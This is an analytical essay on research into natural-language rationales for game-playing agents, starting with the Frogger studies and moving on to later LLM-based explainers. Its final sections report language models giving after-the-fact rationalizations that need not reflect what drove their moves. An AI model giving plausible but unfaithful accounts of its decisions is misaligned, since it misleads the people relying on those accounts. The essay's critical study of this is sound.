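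Training can give the agent indirect information about what lies outside its window. If cars often enter from the side and hit the frog in a certain kind of position, the Q-values for moves into that position will fall. A general remark about cars that might appear could therefore match a pattern in the table, but a remark about a particular truck outside the window could not, because the table has no separate entry for boards that contain that truck.

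A Q-value also does not show which future it is based on. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) demonstrate this with an agent that chooses between an upper and a lower path, then makes a second choice. On either path, the better second choice earns 2 points and the worse one earns 1. Both first moves therefore have a Q-value of 2, so someone who sees only that the starting position has an estimated value of 2 cannot tell which path the agent expects to take. The researchers conclude that explanations of what an agent expects cannot, in general, be recovered from its Q-values after training.

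Their solution is to record more information during training. Alongside the Q-values, the agent learns a "belief map" of the states and actions it expects to follow each move, with later ones given less weight. For the step to the right in the Frogger example, the map would contain that step with a weight of 1, the next hop with a weight of 0.9 and the final hop with a weight of 0.81. Multiplying these weights by the rewards gives back the Q-value:

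1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 100 = 79.1

Yau and colleagues prove that the two always agree when the agent uses tables that start at zero. With such a map, a Frogger agent could truthfully report that it expected to step right and then hop up twice. This would give people the foresight they liked in the complete-view rationales, based on the agent's own plan.

The two Frogger generators had neither the agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of future reward, nor a belief map. Because the agent makes these estimates, describing it as planning is less misleading than it would be for an agent that reacted only to the next square. But the estimates don't mean the agent had the particular plan a rationale describes.

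### Catching mistakes earlier

One participant preferred the complete view because knowing the agent's plans "would allow me to catch mistakes earlier before it makes them". The researchers could have tested this by training an agent with a known weakness, such as misjudging gaps between logs, and letting viewers stop the frog before any move they thought was a mistake. One group would have read focused-view rationales, another complete-view rationales, and a third none. If the participant was right, the complete-view group would have stopped more fatal moves than the other groups without stopping more safe ones.

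The generator's design gives some reason to doubt this result. Its input includes the action the frog has just taken, so the rationale for a bad hop comes too late to prevent it. To prevent one, a viewer would have to rely on plans in earlier rationales. In the published example for the move left, the speaker plans to jump off if a log drifts to the right of the screen. But the agent's next move depends on its Q-table, which the generator does not use, so the frog may do something else.

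Experiments with other systems also give little support to the idea that detail helps people catch mistakes. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) reports that, with more explanation, people tended to have more confidence in the model when it was wrong and were more willing to accept its incorrect predictions. This is close to the opposite of what the Frogger participant expected, although judging a medical classification is a different task from watching an agent play Frogger.

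*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* suggests that expressing certainty accurately might help instead. The researchers measured how often people had more confidence in a correct answer than in an incorrect one, where guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers that stated only how sure the model was, with no evidence of a real difference. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the stated certainty matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer, people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A Frogger generator could express certainty in a similar way if it received the gap between the agent's best and second-best Q-values.

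## What the authors said about trust, from 2017 onwards

From their first paper on, the Frogger researchers expected rationales to make people trust the agent more, but in their experiments they asked participants about satisfaction and confidence instead. In 2020 Ehsan and Riedl began to question whether designers should always aim for more acceptance, and in 2021 they warned that explanations can lead people to trust a system too much.

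### A hypothesis about trust

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan and colleagues hypothesized that rationales would give users "a greater sense of trust or satisfaction". They hoped the method would help bring robots into healthcare, personal services and military teamwork, where misplaced trust can do harm. But the hypotheses for their experiments included satisfaction and not trust.

In the 2017 preprint, the researchers also concede that rationalizations could be "detrimental" to someone who wants to know why an algorithm acted as it did. That describes an engineer looking for a bug, but also the rescue worker in the researchers' own scenario.

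In the 2019 paper, Ehsan and colleagues gave trust a more definite role, arguing that users' perceptions influence their trust in a system and that trust is crucial to whether people adopt it. They chose confidence as one of their measures because earlier research on robots had linked it to trust. Their full argument is that rationales raise confidence, confidence raises trust, and trust leads people to adopt the system. The two studies tested only the first claim, and the researchers took the others from work on other technologies. If all three claims are true, rationales lead more people to use the system, but that is good for them only if the system works.

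The paper comes closest to a finding about trust when it discusses unexpected actions. Ehsan and colleagues write that participants preferred transparent rationales so that they could understand and trust a robot that had surprised them. Participants were asked only which style they would prefer, so the link to trust is the researchers' interpretation of the comments.

They also acknowledge that all their conclusions come from one-time interactions, in which the novelty of an agent explaining its moves may have affected the answers. This seriously limits any claim about trust, because trust usually changes as people see how a machine performs. Participants in the rating study saw five separate hops, so they had little chance to learn how well the frog could cross the road. Over a hundred games, viewers might stop paying attention to the rationales and judge the agent by how often it died.

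### The experiment with growing errors

The researchers proposed early on to add more and more error to the rationales. Doing so could have tested the claim about trust more rigorously, but neither the 2019 paper nor the 2020 retrospective reports such an experiment. The group's later study of people with and without AI training varied the type of explanation, not its accuracy.

The 2019 rating study incidentally tested how very wrong rationales affect trust. It included random remarks from the corpus, which are about as wrong as a rationale can be, and people gave them much lower confidence ratings than the generated rationales. Nobody tested rationales that fell between these two in accuracy.

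The outcome would probably have depended on the kind of error. If a rationale mentions a truck when the lane is empty, viewers can see the mistake, and the 2019 comments suggest that they would lose some confidence in the agent. But nothing on the screen would contradict a rationale claiming that the frog wanted to stay near the centre of the board, even if the agent's Q-values did not favour the centre at all. The researchers could have replaced true reasons with false ones of this second kind in 10%, 50% and then all of the rationales, and people's confidence might not have changed. That result would have shown that confidence depends on how well a rationale fits what is on the screen, and hardly at all on whether it gives the agent's real reasons.

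### Why "rationalization" became "rationale generation"

Ehsan and colleagues give two reasons in the 2019 paper for renaming their method. The word "rationalization" can suggest making excuses, often for something controversial. They also wanted to signal that agency lies with the person who receives and interprets the sentence, not with the agent that produces it.

The old name, "rationalization", suited the 2017 argument, which started from the reasons people make up when pressed. It also gave readers some warning that the stated reason might not be the real one. "Rationale" can mean the actual basis of a decision, so readers left to interpret the word themselves may mistake the stated reason for the real one.

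A more important change was in how the researchers defined explanation. In *Rationalization*, they contrasted their method with explanation, which "implies an accurate account of the underlying decision-making process". In 2019 they instead contrasted explanation with interpretability, and wrote that an explanation aims to give useful information rather than show precisely how a model works. A rationale lacks part of what the first definition expects of an explanation, but it is an ordinary explanation under the second.

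In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan and colleagues place rationale generation among methods whose explanations "approximate the model's behavior", with some loss of scrutability. That description suits methods that train a simple model to imitate a complicated one, because anyone can check how often the two agree. But the Frogger generator receives the agent's move as part of its input and supplies a reason for it, rather than imitating the agent's choices.

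### 2020: should an explanation always win agreement?

Ehsan and Riedl took a more critical view in *Human-centered Explainable AI*. They write that designers who want to foster trust commonly nudge people to find the machine's explanation plausible and accept it. They consider the Frogger work proof that this approach is viable, but ask whether it should be the only one. In some settings, such as detecting fake news, a designer might do better to evoke "reasonable skepticism and critical reflection". No model is always right, so its explanations will sometimes be wrong too. People who can voice disagreement may become more aware of the system's limits.

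Ehsan and Riedl arrived at this question through Critical Technical Practice, an approach that the AI researcher Phil Agre set out in a 1997 book. Researchers who follow it identify the core assumptions of their field, notice what those assumptions lead the field to neglect, and build technology around that. Ehsan and Riedl see the human side as the neglected part of explainable AI.

Their main example is a hospital where an AI system decides the order in which radiologists read scans. If it gets the order wrong, a report may miss its deadline, or an emergency patient may wait. They ask whether the system's explanations should always encourage radiologists to accept the order or should sometimes encourage reflection instead. They leave open how to evaluate explanations that encourage reflection and which tasks call for them.

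In 2019 the researchers suggested letting users contest a rationale, citing evidence that this makes users more satisfied. In 2020 they gave the idea a different purpose and argued that disagreement could help users discover what the system cannot do.

Scepticism helps only if people have something to check. In an invented case, the hospital's system puts a scan first with the rationale that it may show bleeding. The radiologist looks, finds bleeding and concludes that the system recognises it. But the system moved the scan up because it came from the emergency department's scanner, where such cases are common. The radiologist was properly sceptical and still drew the wrong conclusion, because the rationale described the scan correctly but didn't give the system's reason for moving it up. If a patient on an ordinary ward has a bleed, the system will leave that scan at the bottom of the list.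 An explanation that invites scrutiny therefore needs a closer connection with the system's decision than the group's definition of a rationale requires.

### The objection from faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe the problem for language-processing systems in general, and insist on distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness. One of their examples is a separate generator that learns from human-written explanations and then explains another model's decisions. They write that this design favours plausibility and that "there is no faithfulness guarantee". They do not mention Frogger, but its rationale generators fit the description.

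They consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. A judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, might believe that the explanation shows how the program reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible outcome, because it gives the judge no reason to look further.

The objection, applied to trust, is that convincing reasons can make people trust a machine more without helping them judge when to trust it. Suppose an operator rates her confidence, from 0 to 10, in each of two rescue robots with different records. All the numbers in this example are invented.

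| | Reliable robot | Unreliable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Safe routes chosen | 90% | 50% |
| Confidence without rationales | 7 | 4 |
| Confidence with rationales | 9 | 6 |

The rationales raise the operator's trust rating of each robot by two points. If her rule is to send out any robot she rates at 6 or higher, she sent only the reliable one before the rationales and now sends both. Her average trust has risen, her ability to tell the robots apart hasn't changed, and her decisions have become worse.

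The Frogger studies could not have detected this effect, because viewers never saw one player that was better than another. This design was a sensible way to isolate the influence of words, but it also meant that no viewer's confidence could be more accurate than another's.

Collecting more ratings would not answer the objection either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility, so on this view the 2019 ratings are the right evidence that the rationales are plausible, but they are not evidence of how the agent decided.

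Testing whether explanations help people do a task would show a lot about their usefulness but would not settle whether they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a fake explanation that highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking displays and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the classifier's reasoning.

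This case gives the Frogger researchers a possible defence, because it shows that an unfaithful explanation can still improve people's judgement. The defence works only if the explanations look worse when the system is wrong. That might happen in *Frogger*. The generators learned from moves that people had chosen, presumably mostly sensible ones, so an agent's bad move might produce a sentence that is garbled or contradicts the screen. Viewers would then be right to grow suspicious. But the generator might also produce a plausible rationale for a bad move, which would hide the mistake. Comparing the rationales for an agent's good and bad moves would show which happens more often, but the papers contain no such comparison.

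### The researchers' reply

The Frogger researchers never claimed that rationales were faithful. From the beginning, their answer to objections about accuracy was that rationales give lay users a quick account, and other techniques can supplement them where accuracy matters. *Rationalization* called these supplements "deeper, more accurate explanations". By 2019 the researchers were calling them "deeper, more grounded and technical explanations", which sounds more like extra detail for specialists than a correction. They still acknowledged in the 2019 paper that the method gives up an accurate view of the agent's decision-making.

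The reply holds where little depends on the agent's real reasons. A rationale that describes the board correctly helps a player with a computer-controlled companion make sense of the game, and it helps a spectator follow the play. The reply also holds where an engineer has a second tool for inspecting the agent and knows whether to believe the tool or the rationale. Even Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find, and they want measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

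For the rescue worker, the reply depends on the assumption that people will notice when they need the more accurate account, which nobody in the group tested. People have a reason to ask for another explanation when the first one puzzles them, but not when it convinces them, and the generator is good at convincing people. They may therefore turn to the more accurate account less often as the generator's sentences become more plausible.

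The researchers could check this fairly easily by telling half the viewers that a separate program writes the sentences and has no access to the values behind the agent's moves. If those viewers rated their confidence as highly as the others, they would be responding to the rationales as commentary, which is all the reply requires. If their confidence dropped, the others had probably taken the sentences for the agent's own reasons, as many participants in the 2019 preference study did.

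The researchers could also measure how faithful the rationales happen to be. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a method called erasure, which removes the part of the input that an explanation presents as important and checks whether the model's decision changes. For a rationale that mentions a car in front, the researchers would delete that car from the board and look up the agent's new move. In the invented Q-table from the first section, deleting the car raises the value of "up" from −10 to 89, because the frog could then reach the goal in two hops. That is more than the 79.1 for "right", so the agent would go up instead. The car was therefore a reason for its step to the right. The share of rationales that pass this check would be a rough score for faithfulness. The check would be too strict when either of two cars is enough to block a path, because deleting only one would not change the agent's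 move.

### Numbers that nobody could read

Ehsan and Riedl noticed in the comments on the Frogger studies that people familiar with computing differed from others in their confidence and in what they found understandable. They and five co-authors followed this up in *The Who in XAI*, which appeared as a preprint in 2021 and at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, in 2024.

The study reused the three robots from 2018 with two groups of participants, one with a background in AI and one without. The robots crossed a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers, and all three followed the same recorded moves of a trained Q-learning agent. The numerical robot displayed the Q-values for its current state. Each participant saw all three robots, ranked them on confidence, intelligence, understandability, friendliness and whether they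 deserved a second chance, and gave written reasons for the rankings.

People in both groups put what the researchers call "unwarranted faith" in the numbers, and those with an AI background were more inclined to do so. The viewers did not know that the numbers were Q-values or which number belonged to which action. The AI group judged the numerical robot more intelligent, although they found it the hardest to understand. For one of them, mathematics had "an aura of intelligence". Others expected to be able to act on the numbers later, even if they could not understand them yet. Some people without AI training instead took the robot's "cryptic incomprehensibility" itself as a sign of intelligence.

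In the 2018 study, the numerical robot ranked last for satisfaction. Together, the two studies show that the results depend heavily on what participants are asked, since a display can be unsatisfying to read and still make a machine look clever.

The researchers argue that people could do little with the numbers, because a Q-value does not show why one move is better than another and so cannot reveal the cause of a failure. They are right about causes, but the AI group's hope had some basis. If the robot displayed the values in a fixed order, a patient viewer could notice that the first number was the largest whenever the robot went right, and could then predict some moves. Viewers could not do this with the rationales, which came only after each move.

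The participants' faith in the robot's intelligence is easier to criticise, because all three robots made identical moves. By the same reasoning, a robot's behaviour no more justifies extra confidence when it talks about boulders than when it displays a row of numbers. A viewer can at least check a sentence about boulders against the screen, but can't do this with an unlabelled number. Still, in 2019 the group treated the confidence that rationales produced as a benefit, and in 2021 it treated the confidence that numbers produced as a danger.

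The press coverage shifted in a similar way. Georgia Tech's 2019 announcement made the rationales sound closer to human quality than the ratings could show. VentureBeat's 2021 headline presented the new study as a warning: *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds*. The article reports that both groups tended to over-trust AI systems, and "over-trust" is the researchers' own word. But the strongest evidence concerned one type of explanation, unlabelled numbers, and the participants ranked robots in videos without having to rely on the robots themselves. The headline's "experts" is also stronger than the paper's "people with AI background".

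### Explainability pitfalls

Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, used this result to define a wider problem. An explainability pitfall is a harmful effect of an explanation that its designers neither intended nor foresaw, such as misplaced trust or an exaggerated idea of what a system can do. They distinguish it from a dark pattern, a design that deliberately tricks users. A pitfall can become a dark pattern once someone knows about it and exploits it on purpose. The researchers had shown the Q-values in good faith and did not expect them to impress anyone, but a company that has read the study could display invented numbers to impress users.

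Ehsan and Riedl discuss only the numerical robot, but their definition of a pitfall also covers the extra confidence that detailed rationales inspired in 2019. Because a rationale generator works with any agent, a manufacturer could attach a thoughtful-sounding one to a poor robot. The researchers don't suggest that anyone has done so, and they stress that a pitfall doesn't necessarily lead to harm.

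They expect that designers cannot remove such pitfalls completely. They recommend more studies with different kinds of users, and training to help designers and users recognise the problem. For the explanations, they return to the idea of reflection from 2020. People tend to accept an explanation without much thought if it demands no effort, so designers can add some friction to encourage thought. They borrow the term "seamful design" for interfaces that deliberately reveal some of a system's workings and imperfections, which a seamless interface would hide.

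One of their examples is an explanation that prompts the user with what-if questions. Someone watching the frog might ask what it would have done without the car in front. A program can use the Q-table from the first section to find that the frog would have gone up. This answer is short, true of the agent, and understandable to a person with no training. The Frogger generators cannot give it because they need to receive a move before they can write anything. If given the altered board and the move "right", they would produce a reason for going right.

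## After Frogger: later narrators and tests of what people learn from them

The Frogger researchers asked people only for their impressions. Other researchers have since given people tasks with right answers, such as judging how well a frog plays or working out why a robot has stopped. Large language models have also changed how narrators produce their sentences.

### Judging three different frogs

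Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained three Q-learning agents on their own version of Frogger and gave two of them a fault. The high-vision frog could see cars from more than twice as far away as the optimized one, which made it too cautious. The fear-water frog lost 10,000 points for drowning instead of the usual 200, and it learned never to jump towards the river, even when a log was there. The researchers then recorded 2,000 test games for each frog:

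| Frog | Average level reached | Drowned | Hit by a car | Ran out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The researchers analysed answers from 77 people, who watched short video summaries of the three frogs side by side, with no explanations in words. There were 11 kinds of summary, and each person saw six. One kind showed common situations, another rare ones, and another moments when the agent's estimate of its future reward was at a low point.

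Viewers rated the statement "The player is capable of reaching advanced levels." This resembles the 2019 confidence statement about the character's ability to perform its task, but Sequeira and Gervasio could check the answers against the test games. They scored the mismatch between the viewers' comparison of the frogs and the frogs' actual records from 0 (none) to 1. For this statement, the mismatch was 0.00 with summaries of common situations and 0.92 with summaries of rare ones. For a statement about which players needed help, it was 0.73 with common situations and 0.03 with rare ones. No kind of summary gave viewers a correct picture of every frog on every question.

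Viewers also rated their confidence in their answers, and these ratings hardly varied with the kind of summary. People misled by the clips were therefore about as confident as people who had judged correctly. The summary that mixed clips of every kind was a partial exception, as it produced both the lowest confidence and poor judgements.

The scoring is least reliable for the fear-water frog. Sequeira and Gervasio write that this frog had the most difficulty jumping onto logs, and that viewers wrongly thought it needed practice everywhere. But they scored the answers about practice by where each frog had died, and this one never drowned, so a viewer who correctly said it needed practice at the river would have lost marks.

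The experiment shows that the choice of clips alone can change how able an agent seems, so the five hops in the 2019 study may have influenced its confidence ratings too. The experiment did not test rationales, but its frogs would suit such a test. Suppose the fear-water frog steps sideways on the grass before the river. A Frogger rationale generator, given the board and the move, might well write about avoiding a car, because players often gave that reason for a sidestep. The rationale would sound sensible but hide the frog's main fault.

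### Finding out why a robot stopped

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested people on a household version of the rescue worker's problem of finding out why a robot has failed. A simulated robot tried to move an object from a table to a kitchen counter and stopped because of one of six faults. Participants had to choose the cause and the remedy.

One group read only which action had failed, for example that the robot could not find the object. A second also read the reason, such as that the object was hidden from view. Two more groups read the same two kinds of explanation with the robot's last successful action added, and a fifth read no explanation. Everyone first diagnosed six failures without help, so the researchers could measure each person's improvement. They excluded 10 people who made no mistakes in that first round, which left 70.

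People who read a reason improved more at naming the fault than people who read only the failed action (p = 0.014). They were also better at choosing the remedy than people who got no explanation (p = 0.007), but not clearly better than those who read only the failed action. This comparison is similar to the 2018 one between the rationale robot and the announcing robot, but it measures what people could do with the reasons. It supports the Frogger researchers' view that giving a reason is more valuable than announcing the action, at least when the reason is true.

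These reasons were true because the researchers had created the faults and written the explanations to match. Das and colleagues argue that Frogger-style rationales would not have worked here, since they come from the remarks of non-experts and could not distinguish between faults that look alike. A robot may fail to pick up a carton because its arm cannot reach it or its camera cannot detect it, and a spectator might explain both failures the same way. The argument is convincing, but the researchers did not test it, since no group in the experiment read such rationales.

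They then adapted the Frogger encoder-decoder network to write the explanations. Its input included the robot's speed, its distance from the object and the status of each of its actions (active, completed or failed), so unlike the Frogger generators, it received information from inside the system it was explaining. After training on scenes in a kitchen, it produced exactly the right sentence for about 82% of failures in an unfamiliar office. Each cause of failure had its own scripted wording, so exact matching is a fair test, and the task is closer to choosing among six diagnoses than to writing freely.

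In a second study with 41 people, participants were better at finding faults with the generated explanations than with no explanation (p < 0.001). The improvement for remedies fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). The researchers found no difference between the generated and the hand-written explanations, but with only 12 to 15 people in each group they could easily have missed one. They had also picked the best of ten trained networks by its performance on the same office scenes they then showed to participants, so the results may slightly overstate how well the method works.

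### Liking one explanation and deciding better with another

In the 2019 preference study, most people chose detailed rationales for a robot that had just made a mistake. A later experiment gives a reason to doubt that the explanations people prefer are the ones that help most. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked people whether the fat content of a meal in a photograph exceeded a certain percentage. A simulated AI system gave advice, which was wrong for a quarter of the 24 meals, and explained it either by listing the ingredients it had recognised or by showing four photographs of meals it had identified as similar.

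The 65 people who saw explanations saw both ingredient lists and photographs. They trusted the system more when it listed ingredients (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), and 63% preferred that version. When the advice was wrong, however, they answered correctly less often with the ingredient lists (48%) than with the photographs (63%).

Buçinca and colleagues also asked 183 other people to predict the system's answer instead of judging the meal themselves. Of these, 62% preferred the photographs, and people predicted equally well with either kind of explanation. A researcher who had run only this test would have concluded that the two were equally useful. Similarly, if the Frogger researchers had paused a video and asked viewers what the frog would do next, correct predictions would have shown that viewers had learned something about the agent, but not that they would step in at the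 right moment. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a prediction task forces people to study the explanations, which they may not bother to do when making their own decisions.

In a third, smaller study, 11 people thought aloud while judging the meals, and their preferences resembled those in the prediction task. The researchers think talking made people reason more carefully. If so, Frogger players who had to explain every hop may have played more deliberately than they normally would, and the remarks in the corpus may describe that more careful play.

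### Advice for the frog

Harrison later helped to turn the Frogger players' remarks into advice for a learning agent. Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, used the 2019 corpus, in which they count 1,935 unique examples. One network looks at a picture of the game and writes a piece of advice. A second reads the advice along with the picture and gives each action a score. A third learns from rewards in the usual way and produces scores of its own. The system combines the two sets of scores:

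action probabilities = softmax(α · advice scores + (1 − α) · experience scores)

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The weight α shrinks in steps during training, and after about 6,000 games the agent relies on experience alone.

With frequent rewards, the advised agent learned to play much sooner than one without advice, which needed about 4,000 games to start making progress. When the only rewards were for reaching the goal and for dying, the advised agent still learned to reach the goal, but the agent without advice learned to stand still because that brought no penalty.

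The experiment does not show that the language caused the difference in performance. The corpus pairs each remark with a player's move, so the network that scores actions could have learned to copy the moves without using the words. Harrison's earlier study included an agent that learned from the same demonstrations without language, but Tasrin and colleagues compared their agent only with one that had no human help.

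Sentences in this system, unlike rationales, can influence the next move, but they are no longer meant for people. The researchers removed common words from the corpus, and one published example reads "moved left get better position next move forward get around tunnel".

### From a decision tree to a sentence

The Frogger generators had to learn both English and the reasons for moves from about 2,000 remarks. A large language model has already learned to write from a vast amount of text, so it needs no corpus of players' remarks. What it lacks is information about the particular agent. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, supply this with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. They build on a three-step method from a preprint, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), and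 it works as follows:

1. **Fit the tree.** The system watches the agent play and trains a decision tree to choose the same actions in the same situations. It does this once for each agent.
2. **Find the path.** To explain a move, it runs the current situation through the tree and records the questions and answers that lead to the action.
3. **Write the explanation.** It puts this path into words with a template and gives it to the language model, together with the action, a description of the task and a few worked examples. The language model then writes an explanation based on the path.

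For the fear-water frog, the tree might contain the rule "if there is a log ahead, do not go up", because the frog behaves that way in game after game. The language model could then report that the frog avoids the river even when it could cross, which a Frogger generator could not learn from a single move.

| | Frogger generators of 2018 and 2019 | Zhang and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|
| Input for each explanation | all or part of the board, the frog's position, its last move and its lives | the path through the tree, the move, a task description and worked examples |
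| Information about the agent | one move | a tree fitted to many moves |
| Source of the English | remarks by 60 players | the language model's earlier training |

Zhang and colleagues tested the difference with simulated rescue workers in a building full of rubble. One type of worker cleared rubble as soon as it found any, while another explored every room first. In some situations both types would make the same move for different reasons, and a Frogger generator could not tell the two apart.

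In 20 such ambiguous situations involving the exploring workers, explanations based on the tree named the right strategy 90% of the time but the workers' immediate goal only 35% of the time. The language model, GPT-4, never named the right strategy when it received a list of earlier situations and actions instead of the path, or when it received no information about past behaviour. It assumed that a rescue worker would clear rubble first, so with workers who did, it was right 60% to 70% of the time even without the path.

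The explanations also depend on how well the tree represents the agent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a tree that copies an agent's choices may not reflect how the agent makes them. They tested accuracy on agents that followed hand-written rules, because they needed to know the true reasons for the agents' choices. A decision tree probably imitates such an agent more easily than it would a neural network.

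### What people did with these explanations

Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 people to predict a rescue worker's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. Explanations based on the tree multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about four. Someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right about 80% of the time. People predicted about as well with these explanations as with a human expert's.

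Tree-based explanations multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 14 compared with explanations based on the list of past moves. This advantage is bigger than the one they had over no explanation, which suggests that the list-based explanations made predictions worse. An explanation can mislead people about what an agent will do next even if it sounds reasonable and names only objects that exist.

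People nevertheless liked the two kinds about equally. Some noticed that a list-based explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still rated it as highly or higher, reasoning that it could have been true of some other agent. People also preferred the expert's explanations to the tree-based ones, although neither gave them a clear advantage in predicting moves. These results give a more direct reason to be cautious about the Frogger ratings than the food experiment does, because they come from explanations of an agent's moves.

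Participants also marked statements they thought were false. Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between these marks and the statements the language model had invented, and they conclude that people cannot reliably detect invented content. Their data are too imprecise to support such a firm conclusion. The estimated odds ratio is 1.62, where 1 would mean no link, but its standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 10, so participants may have been unable to spot invented statements or fairly good at it.

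### Checking what a narrator knows

To explain correctly why a move was good, a language model must be able to distinguish good moves from bad ones. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, tested this ability without human raters. They used a model checker, a program that works through every possible course of a small game or planning task and calculates the exact chance of success from each situation. They asked language models questions with known answers, such as which action was best or whether the goal was still within reach.

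Across seven tasks, the strongest of three models passed 85% of the tests and a second passed 70%. The smallest passed 43%, below the 51% for random answers. In Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a slippery grid without falling into a hole, the two larger models picked a best action in only 55% of the cases, compared with 27% for random choice. Gross and Spieker had selected difficult cases, and they warn that the results may not apply to other models, including commercial ones.

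Their questions are about the best possible play, not a particular agent's habits. A model with a perfect score could still misinterpret the fear-water frog, because it could explain why a good player might wait on the grass but not why this frog always does. The researchers consider knowledge of good play necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

Other recent systems connect the language model more closely to the agent. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) use language models to interpret a user's question and run a suitable analysis of the agent's policy, such as examining what would have happened under a different action. They tested this on an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks and report that the system usually chose the right analysis. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) describes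 a method for turning written explanations back into rules that a program can check for correctness.

### When the player writes its own reasons

Language models can also play Frogger. In *Frog Soup*, Li, Hao and Fulop (2025) gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini the positions of the objects in the Atari version and let it choose each move. Without any training on the game or feedback on its rewards, the model reached the tenth of 12 lanes and scored 32 points in its best run. It scored 45 in a run where the researchers also showed it the rewards for its past moves.

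The model writes out its reasoning before it moves, and Li and colleagues used this text to look for the causes of its mistakes. They found that it tended to go up even when that was risky, because it had often gone up before. They also had it review a finished game and write advice for the next one. Much of the advice was accurate, but the score fell from 45 to 21, which they attribute to missing details, such as the exact speed of the cars.

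Even when the model that makes a move also gives the reason for it, that reason may not be what determined the move. *TriEx* (2026) compared the reasons that language models gave for their moves in a card game with the moves and with facts such as the odds of winning. Most reasons passed this check in the simple opening stage, but many more looked like after-the-fact rationalizations once the game became complicated. The check catches reasons that conflict with the game, but not those that fit the game and played no part in the choice. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a language model to decide when and how to intervene. After training, the type of intervention named in the model's reasoning matched the correct label in up to 47% of cases, compared with 38% before, but the paper warns against taking this as evidence that the reasoning had become more faithful. With a single model, researchers can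 at least test whether the written reasoning influenced the action, for instance by altering the text and seeing whether the action changes. They can't run this test on a separate narrator that writes after the move, as the Frogger generators do.
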